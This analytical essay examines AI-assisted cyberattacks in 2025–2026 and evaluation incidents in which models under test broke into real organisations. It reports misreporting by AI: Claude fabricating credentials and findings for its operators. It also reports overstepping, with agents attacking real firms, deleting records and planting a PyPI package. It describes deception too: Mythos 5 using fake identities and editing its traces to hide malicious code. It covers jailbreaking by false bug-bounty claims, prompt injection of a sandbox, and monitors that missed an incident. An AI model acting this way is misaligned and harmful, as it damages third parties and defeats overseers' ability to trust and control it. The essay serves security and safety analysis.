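Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham told the House that Claude had also reported successes that had not happened.

Nobody intended the false reports. The operators wanted working passwords, and Anthropic didn't want the attack at all. If a hospital relied on a test result that an agent had invented, the harm would be an accident. Here the false reports mainly slowed the attackers and may have spared some of the victims, so they were not an accident in the usual sense of unintended harm. But they were the kind of malfunction that causes accidents, and they occurred during a deliberate crime. If a false finding had led the operators to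 approve an attack on an uninvolved company's server, that event would have been both misuse and an accident, but Anthropic reports no such case.

The fabrications also make the 80 to 90 per cent figure harder to interpret, because a measure based on the volume of requests counts time spent producing false findings as work. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, but its worked example allows only 2 to 10 minutes for reviewing one to four hours of the agent's output. The operators may have checked the results at other times, in which case the human share was larger than the example suggests. Or they may have approved the next stage after a quick look, in which case they had less control than the word "approval" implies.

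The number of victims is also uncertain, because Claude's claims of success could be false. Anthropic says it "validated" the handful of intrusions it reports and notified the affected organisations, but it does not say how it validated them.

### The objections and the replies

Anthropic's report did not include technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attacker used, which security companies often publish with their reports. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained no actionable intelligence. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist known as djnn complained that readers could verify very little, since Anthropic had not said which tools the group used, what it took or who was at risk. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had included indicators the month before in its report on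 another suspected Chinese group, which Volexity believed was using language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham said that the recipients included rival AI developers. Private sharing helps those organisations defend themselves, but it gives independent researchers no way to check the account. In 2026, Anthropic published indicators for later cases. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also argued that AI threatens defenders' ability to make attackers' work harder "via static detections alone". If so, indicators will be less useful for catching intruders, but they would still help outsiders verify a report.

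Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but objected that readers still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated beyond what standard tools could do, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had intervened. Those details would also show what the 80 to 90 per cent figure means. The MITRE entry does not supply them. It matches the campaign to about two dozen known techniques, but nearly every line cites Anthropic's report, so the entry is not a second source for Anthropic's claims.

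In its full report, Anthropic gave almost no reasons for blaming China. Klein and Graham later gave some. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, stopped at weekends and were inactive during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

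Office hours suggest a time zone and a regular job, but they do not identify an employer, and a careful group could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. MITRE ATT&CK is more cautious and calls the group "likely China nexus". Analysts usually recognise a group by its habitual tools and techniques. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on AI agents that imitate known hacking groups, warns that this method may stop working as AI-driven operations become common. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which many other people use.

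Some critics found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state group to build something in-house, and inferred that this one wanted Washington to notice. Graham told the House that the group chose Claude because American models were the best available, and he credited their lead partly to US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. There is little public evidence for either explanation. The dispute matters a great deal for diplomacy, but the campaign would be classified as misuse whichever government or gang was behind it.

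Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have commercial interests in the matter. Its report advises companies to adopt AI for defence, which it sells, and Graham used the campaign to argue for export controls and more government testing of models. Meta, which released models that anyone could download, had an opposing interest.

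These interests justify asking for better evidence, but they do not show that the account is false. Anthropic also disclosed facts that weakened its story, such as the fabrications and the many failed attempts, and it corrected the request rate the day after publication. Ajao told Live Science that the hallucinated findings and the small number of successes were among the details that "ring true".

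Some of the exaggeration came from the press. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's report as saying that such campaigns used to require "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation", but neither phrase is in the report. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number it targeted.

The critics were right that the tools were ordinary. Beaumont told Ars Technica (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025) that the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic agrees, writing that the group's custom work went into connecting existing tools, and Graham told the House that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The disagreement is over whether this matters. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit, a long-established hacking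 toolkit that was useful but did not make attacks much more severe. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought this comparison missed the point. He called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely orchestrated them.

Mitrokotsa's view that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies is more convincing for the early phases than for the later ones. Wilkes has the stronger argument where the work required judgment. A script can scan a network or try a list of passwords, and the attackers' framework could have moved from one phase to the next without a language model. But it is much harder to write a script that reads an unfamiliar company's files and picks out the proprietary information.

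Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people would have done better. Four of the 30 attempts succeeded, or 13 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable figure for human teams attacking the same kind of target, so the two can't yet be compared. A spy agency may accept a low success rate if one operator can do the work of ten, particularly when the breached targets include government agencies.

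Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get such good results from models that frustrated everyone else. He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted "90% of the time". This misreads the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not the share of requests it fulfilled. Anthropic has not said how often Claude refused or failed. Tentler's broader doubt about whether an agent could carry an attack through many stages was more reasonable in 2025. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy institute's memo, described the campaign as apparently the first public example of AI systems autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets.

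Evidence against that doubt soon accumulated. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, told the House about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, recounts how an agent system made up of models under evaluation carried out an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face from start to finish in July 2026, taking thousands of separate actions. By then little doubt remained that an agent could connect the stages of an attack, but this does not establish how much of the work Claude did for GTG-1002 a year earlier.

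## Cases and account counts disclosed in 2026

In operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found GTG-1002's way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The company concluded in September 2026 that GTG-1002 was not an exception. Few groups have the staff to build their own attack framework, but some of these attackers could instead download a free one that did much the same job.

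Anthropic writes that most of the cyber operations in its report were "enabled by AI via direct execution or orchestration", meaning that the model ran commands on the victims' systems or directed other agents. The finding covers about half a dozen hand-picked groups, so it doesn't show how common such operations are. It does show that similar cases followed those of 2025, and that the later attackers included a political activist as well as criminals and spies.

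These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable model lines, and points to the safeguards on those models. Attackers may also have had fewer chances to use them, since Guru and colleagues wrote in June that Anthropic was still studying the offensive abilities of its most capable model before offering it to the wider public.

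### Who chose the targets, who acted and who checked

Four of the groups divided the work with their agents in noticeably different ways. The table follows Anthropic's account of each.

| Group | Organisations | Who chose the targets | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian spies | More than 20 targeted | An operator, one target at a time | Phishing, break-ins and theft under direction; some theft on a schedule | Directed intrusions and adjusted the agents' workflows |
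| GTG-50014, suspected criminal affiliates | No total published | Operators set broad goals; exposed passwords and keys supplied many victims | Much of the work inside networks, and nearly all of it in one case | Sold data and extorted victims |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | About 50 targeted | Operators chose the sectors; scans added targets | Reconnaissance, the search for flaws, and work inside networks | Read the output and took part in some intrusions |
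| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | The hacktivist, on political grounds | Reconnaissance, code review and bulk copying of records | Published the stolen data |

GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments, embassies and defence companies, and Anthropic links it to a known Russian espionage group, Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic uses it as the example of an operation in which a person made every targeting decision and the agent carried out the orders. But other parts of the operation ran without anyone present, so no single label for autonomy fits all of it. Agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

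GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One French-speaking operator ran a program that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Most of that operator's confirmed breaches began with keys from this search or a similar one. Those companies became targets because their keys were found, not because the operator had chosen them beforehand. Anthropic adds that such operators would set a general goal, let the AI keep trying until it succeeded, and often did not understand the network the AI was working in.

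Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work," which could refer to the 34 hours or to the whole breach, and does not explain how it measured the agents' share. The speed is consistent with other breaches in the group. In one, the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

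The operators of GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. Anthropic describes two undergraduates as being among the operators, while CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the operation to those two students. One operator had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so they were not all beginners. Their agents searched for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, even while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents scanned the internet for exposed systems, and each scan added targets for the next.

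Anthropic writes that GTG-10007's operators did hands-on work only against victims inside China. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are right, agents took those records without a person doing hands-on work in the intrusion. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion, and it may mean something narrower by "hands-on".

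GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026 and got into a third of them. GTG-1002 had got into about one in eight of its targets, but those were probably much better defended than a party's website. The hacktivist used agents to copy about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist also combined stolen data with earlier leaks in a dark-web search engine, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. Sub-agents vetted findings from different AI models, doing some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators had done themselves.

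Anthropic cautions that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. This holds best for making money. It is more doubtful for choosing targets, because in GTG-50014 and GTG-10007 the operators set a rule for finding victims and the software applied it. It is also doubtful for reviewing results, since a scheduled job that copies a victim's files does the harm before anyone looks at the results.

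All four cases are still misuse. A criminal who sends agents after every exposed key intends the thefts, just as a burglar who tries every door on a street intends to rob whichever house is unlocked. But GTG-1002's operators had approved particular stages against particular targets, which tied a person to the attack at several points. When an operator sets only a general goal, an investigator can show that the operator wanted to steal, but perhaps not that the operator knew who the victims were.

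More autonomous attacks were not reliably more damaging. In several of the most serious compromises Anthropic reports, a person directed every step. Anthropic thinks autonomy matters mainly because it reduces the time an operator spends on each victim, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that previously would not have justified the effort.

### Stolen keys and a hijacked system

Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user intends, and a developer normally identifies its users by their accounts. Several of these attackers used accounts that belonged to someone else. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer.

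GTG-50029 ran its whole month-long campaign on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public code packages for keys and switched between them, so the attack traffic mixed with the owners' normal traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates found keys inside the networks they broke into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own, and that a stolen key gives an attacker free computing power, cover and something to sell.

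The cover matters for classification because Anthropic's records of such a session list an innocent company as the user, and that company may be another of the attacker's victims. The attack is still misuse, because the person giving the instructions meant harm. But an investigator has to separate two parties' requests under one account, and a ban would cut off the victim along with the thief. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whose behaviour would have to change, both the thief and the programmer who left the key in public code qualify, and they associated such carelessness with accidents.

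Paying customers may be wrong about which model they are using. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Those customers would have appeared in Anthropic's traffic without having chosen to use Claude.

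GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group, used an innocent AI company's own system to steal the company's credentials. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms, and in one case it sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data. It then targeted AI companies, one of which ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The group planted instructions in material that the sandbox processed, a technique called prompt injection. This caused the sandbox to output the credentials it held, including the company's keys to several developers' models.

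The group used the stolen keys to keep attacking the company and to attack others. Within about four days it had tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen times and failed each time.

The leak of the keys from the sandbox is hard to classify as misuse or accident. Neither the company running the system nor its developer wanted it to happen, so from their side it was an accident. But an outsider caused it deliberately, and so misused an AI system in the broad sense of the word. It is unclear whether the attacker was also a "user" of the sandbox, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires, because the attacker had only supplied text for it to process.

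Anthropic does not say which part of the sandbox followed the planted instructions or which model, if any, was involved. If a model followed them with no sign that they came from an outsider, Shah and colleagues would presumably call its behaviour a mistake. Either way, part of the remedy is for the company's engineers to keep valuable keys away from systems that read untrusted text. Anthropic advises protecting AI keys as carefully as any other production password.

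### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Their study is the closest thing to a count of how often attackers delegate an intrusion to an agent. Automated filters and human investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations. Any step that a summary left out would be missing from the count.

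Most of these accounts used the model to prepare attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of them, or 67.3 per cent, used it to develop malware, or 69 per cent if related kinds of offensive tooling are included. Almost as many, 64.7 per cent, used it to disguise files or code, and 55.9 per cent used it to collect data from a compromised machine. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a victim's network.

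The study also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, its main measure. The score combined the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, partly so that the score could register dangerous accidents as well as misuse. They give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and inadvertently produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Because the user has no harmful intent, a multiplied score would be zero, even though the program is dangerous. However, the team scored only accounts banned for malicious activity, so the study contains no count of such accidents.

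High-risk accounts differed from the rest mainly in what they did after a break-in. They were three to five times as likely to use the model for tasks such as extracting passwords from a compromised machine or logging in to other machines, which is known as lateral movement. Accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques had a similar correlation, at 0.27. Whether people used the chatbot, the coding agent or their own software made no measurable difference.

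GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the framework that let the agent link those techniques and choose what to do next.

This result comes partly from how the team built the score. The score gives some of its highest weights to lateral movement and password extraction, so accounts that used a model for them were bound to score higher. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing that component from the score, and the ranking barely changed. They do not report the same check for the weights on techniques. The simple count supports a safer finding, that few of the accounts they studied used a model inside a victim's network.

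It may have become less rare. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw the model used more often to list the accounts on a victim's network and automate the removal of data, and less often to build tools or write phishing messages. These changes in use were modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

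The 6.5 per cent figure could be too high or too low because of how accounts entered the study. An agent that spends hours inside a network leaves a long record, which makes the account easier to detect and analyse, so the study may overstate this kind of use. An attacker who hides behind a stolen key, or splits the work into innocent-looking pieces, is easier to miss. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one "actor", although GTG-1002 used many accounts. They do not report how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, and their data covers only Anthropic's models.

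The low figure in this study is compatible with the September finding that most operations used direct execution or orchestration. The study's figure is a share of banned accounts, while the September finding describes a few operations that Anthropic chose because they stood out. Most of the September cases also came later. Together, the findings suggest that typical malicious customers still used a model to prepare attacks, while the most ambitious ones increasingly had it carry them out.

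### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI described 2025 in much less alarming terms than Anthropic did. That October, a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. Its accompanying report found no evidence that its models had given them new tactics or offensive abilities. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. An agent can, however, carry out a whole attack by itself using methods that defenders have known for years.

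OpenAI's later reports contain little about autonomy in intrusions because they concentrate on other kinds of abuse. The case studies in its February 2026 report deal mainly with scams and covert influence campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a think tank. However, outside investigators found that attackers had used OpenAI's models in at least two intrusion campaigns in which agents did much of the work, one against Mexican government bodies and one against at least 14 organisations. OpenAI said in February that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

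Google's Threat Intelligence Group can look beyond Google's own model because it draws on both Gemini records and investigations by Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in. Its regular reports show an uneven change over about a year. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers deployed malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was more restrained, and described attackers in late 2025 as using AI to work more productively on reconnaissance, fraudulent messages and malware development.

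By May 2026, Google was describing the model as "no longer merely a passive advisor". Its main example was a suspected Chinese group that used publicly available agent software against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agent kept a running record of what it found and switched between scanning tools based on its own reasoning, while other agents looked for weaknesses and tested them. This is good evidence of autonomous reconnaissance, but Google does not report that the agents broke in. In the same edition, Google found that attackers, like other users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting.

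The May edition also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and receives instructions for where to tap or swipe. The operator supplies a goal, and nobody needs to read the exchange between the program and the model. A malicious person is still behind the requests, but they come from the victim's own phone, and a developer looking at a single request would see only a question about the layout of a screen.

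Google used stronger language in the autumn, titling its September edition "From Prompting to Autonomy". *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarised Google's warning that attackers were using agents to automate stages of an attack and harvest credentials with less human direction. In November, Google announced in a headline that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The companion notice, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), promotes a security product alongside the report. Like Anthropic, Google has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, but it reached a similar conclusion using evidence that Anthropic did not supply.

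### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Critics had complained that outsiders could verify almost nothing in the espionage report. Outsiders could verify more in 2026, because Microsoft had also observed the GTG-20006 campaign, from the victims' side. Microsoft (2026) described in July how attackers took control of hotel Wi-Fi networks and used them to send guests malware disguised as software updates. Anthropic's September report describes the same method and refers to Microsoft's report. Both companies connect the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The malware names also overlap. Anthropic lists "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft's analysis includes a "Cloud Sync Service".

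The two accounts are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation. But Microsoft did its own analysis of the malware, and it credits the security firm ReliaQuest with reporting part of the activity a week earlier. This gives good reason to believe the campaign happened largely as Anthropic describes.

Microsoft gives less evidence about the role of AI. It says the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations, but doesn't give a share or describe what the agents decided. Microsoft thought a model might have helped write one piece of malware because the code had tidy, explanatory comments. It also found a control panel that let operators browse a victim's files, take screenshots and type commands. The panel shows that people could intervene, but not how often they did.

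Records that attackers left behind are more useful on this question. In one case, investigators examined a compromised Linux server on which an attacker had installed both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that they recovered over a thousand session logs and traced breaches of at least 14 organisations. The attacker had presented the work as an authorised security test. According to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the material included the attacker's prompts, the agents' tool use and records of policy violations. Anthropic had not published this kind of evidence about either of its 2025 cases.

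The Israeli security company Gambit Security obtained similar material on several attackers. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes six weeks of logs from the ransomware group Aurora, whose operator used the coding agent Cursor against ten organisations in April and May 2026. Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers Gambit's study of three unrelated attackers, one of whom used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations. The three attackers also used AI to pick out valuable business information.

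Recovered records are also a biased sample, because they come from attackers who left a server exposed or lost control of one, and careful attackers may work differently. But the records do not depend on what a developer noticed or decided to publish, and the cases involve several companies' agents. The pattern of agent-run intrusion is therefore unlikely to have been limited to Claude or to have resulted from how Anthropic chose cases.

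Gambit's best-known case is an attack on Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that Claude Code executed about 75 per cent of the remote commands sent to the agencies' computers. This figure counts commands, so its unit is clearer than that of Anthropic's 80 to 90 per cent for GTG-1002, but one cannot tell from it who made the decisions.

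Gambit reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists and civil registry files, but SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The evidence for the attack itself is stronger than the evidence for the amount stolen. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

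The Mexican records also show how the model reacted to a cover story, which the published material on GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 does not. The attacker claimed to be working for a bug bounty, a reward organisations offer for finding flaws in their systems. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Claude balked when the attacker added rules such as deleting logs. The attacker repeated the claim of authorised research in other forms, and Claude eventually complied and ran thousands of commands. The attack is plainly misuse, but Claude had raised the possibility of malicious intent before it went ahead. On Shah and colleagues' wide reading of "knowingly", the case for also calling its behaviour misalignment is therefore stronger than it was for GTG-1002.

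One of the victims was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to analyse that part of the attack. Dragos' report, *AI in the Breach*, draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. After entering the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment. It identified the server, judged it a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried many passwords on it. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

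Dragos cautions against overstating the case. It has not seen AI autonomously compromise or disrupt industrial systems, and it found that the model used familiar methods and added no new ability to attack such equipment. But Dragos also says the attacker had no previous aim of attacking control systems and showed no real knowledge of them. In the 2025 cases, the agents mainly chose how to achieve the attackers' aims, whereas in Monterrey Claude added an aim that the attacker had apparently not thought of. The attacker asked for a broad attack and is responsible for starting it. But if a password had worked and the water supply had failed, the model's choice of target might have led the attacker to cause a disaster they never intended.

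## Intrusions by models under test, with no malicious user

Some of what AI models did to outside organisations during security tests in 2026 resembled the criminal and espionage cases. The models used other people's passwords, published malicious software and copied private data. But the people running the tests had told them to attack practice targets to measure the models' abilities, and wanted nothing from the real victims.

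OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed such incidents between 21 July and 4 August. In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise, typically a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice system to find hidden text. Testers usually switch off cyber classifiers, the filters that block attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do.

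### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and added a fourth incident, from January, in September. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Each prompt gave the model a fictional scenario and a machine to break into, and stated that the model had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the open internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

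The models had therefore received a false account that made their attacks look harmless, much as Claude had from the espionage group GTG-1002. The group's operators lied about having permission, whereas Anthropic's staff believed what they wrote. A model cannot directly tell a lie in its prompt from an honest error. It can only notice signs that the account is wrong, and these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time for such signs to appear.

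In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional practice target, found a real company online whose website had the same name, and attacked that company. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact in its July report. The September report adds that the model deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

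Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target, a fictional company, by getting the company's systems to install a malicious package from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model spent most of the run getting an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its company's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the session ran out while the model was preparing another.

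Early in this run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet it had reached must be simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When the security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

An internal research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it, tested whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring systems were targets meant for other contestants and broke into them. It stopped more than 400 actions after the first break-in, when it saw the name of a real company and declared the company out of scope.

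In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. By September, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of this run and did not consider it more severe than the others. The break-in might have been prevented if the test had given the model a way to give up.

Only the research model stopped because it had recognised that the victim was real. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was its newest. It was less encouraged in September, after it re-ran the session from that point and the model usually continued.

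### Why the searches give no failure rate

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The incidents covered six runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not a failure rate, because Anthropic has not said how many runs had a working connection, or in how many of those the model had any reason to look beyond its practice target. Runs without a connection are no evidence of restraint, since the model could not have broken into anyone else's system.

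The search also missed the January incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set, which included the incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million gives about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate implied by the July figures. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in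 which a break-in was never likely, not because the models had become safer.

The second search makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked another serious break-in. It is weaker evidence about minor ones, because Anthropic reports only that it found no other cases of "similar or worse severity". The result also depends on how well Claude judged the flagged transcripts. Anthropic found that a different set of monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

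Even a count limited to runs with a live connection would need careful interpretation, because the runs were not independent. In four of the seven, the model attacked the same company because those runs used the same exercise, which had an unlucky choice of name.

### The British tests, with internet access given on purpose

AISI's figures are closer to a failure rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a single hacking challenge in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs involved at nine, so the 10 runs can be broken down by model.

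| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These rates apply to one challenge under unusual conditions. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

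In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

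AISI's testers had switched off the cyber classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. They thought models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) did not need the instruction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify an incident by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent it. By that test, this looks like an accident, since more caution from the testers could have prevented it.

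The agent's attempts at concealment complicate that answer, because an agent that edits its own traces is harder to describe as unaware that anyone would object. The agent may still have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, and in August AISI said it could not yet be certain how far the agent believed this. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the company's own four incidents.

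### What the victim could see

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems because they inferred the company might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

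Hugging Face had no way of knowing this. Its security team detected an intruder, stopped it and began to reconstruct what it had done. In its disclosure of 16 July, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company blamed an "agentic security-research harness" and said the model behind it was "still not known". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

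OpenAI also took a week to connect its test to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face was meanwhile investigating as an apparent crime. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July and its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. Its staff first contacted Hugging Face to have some exposed credentials replaced, and on 20 July they concluded that they were probably dealing with the intrusion Hugging Face had reported.

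Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. From these, the company could tell that an agent had done the work, and how, but not whether the person who started the agent was a thief, a spy or an engineer running a test. The phrase "security-research harness" did not settle the question either, because GTG-1002 had also used ordinary security-testing tools.

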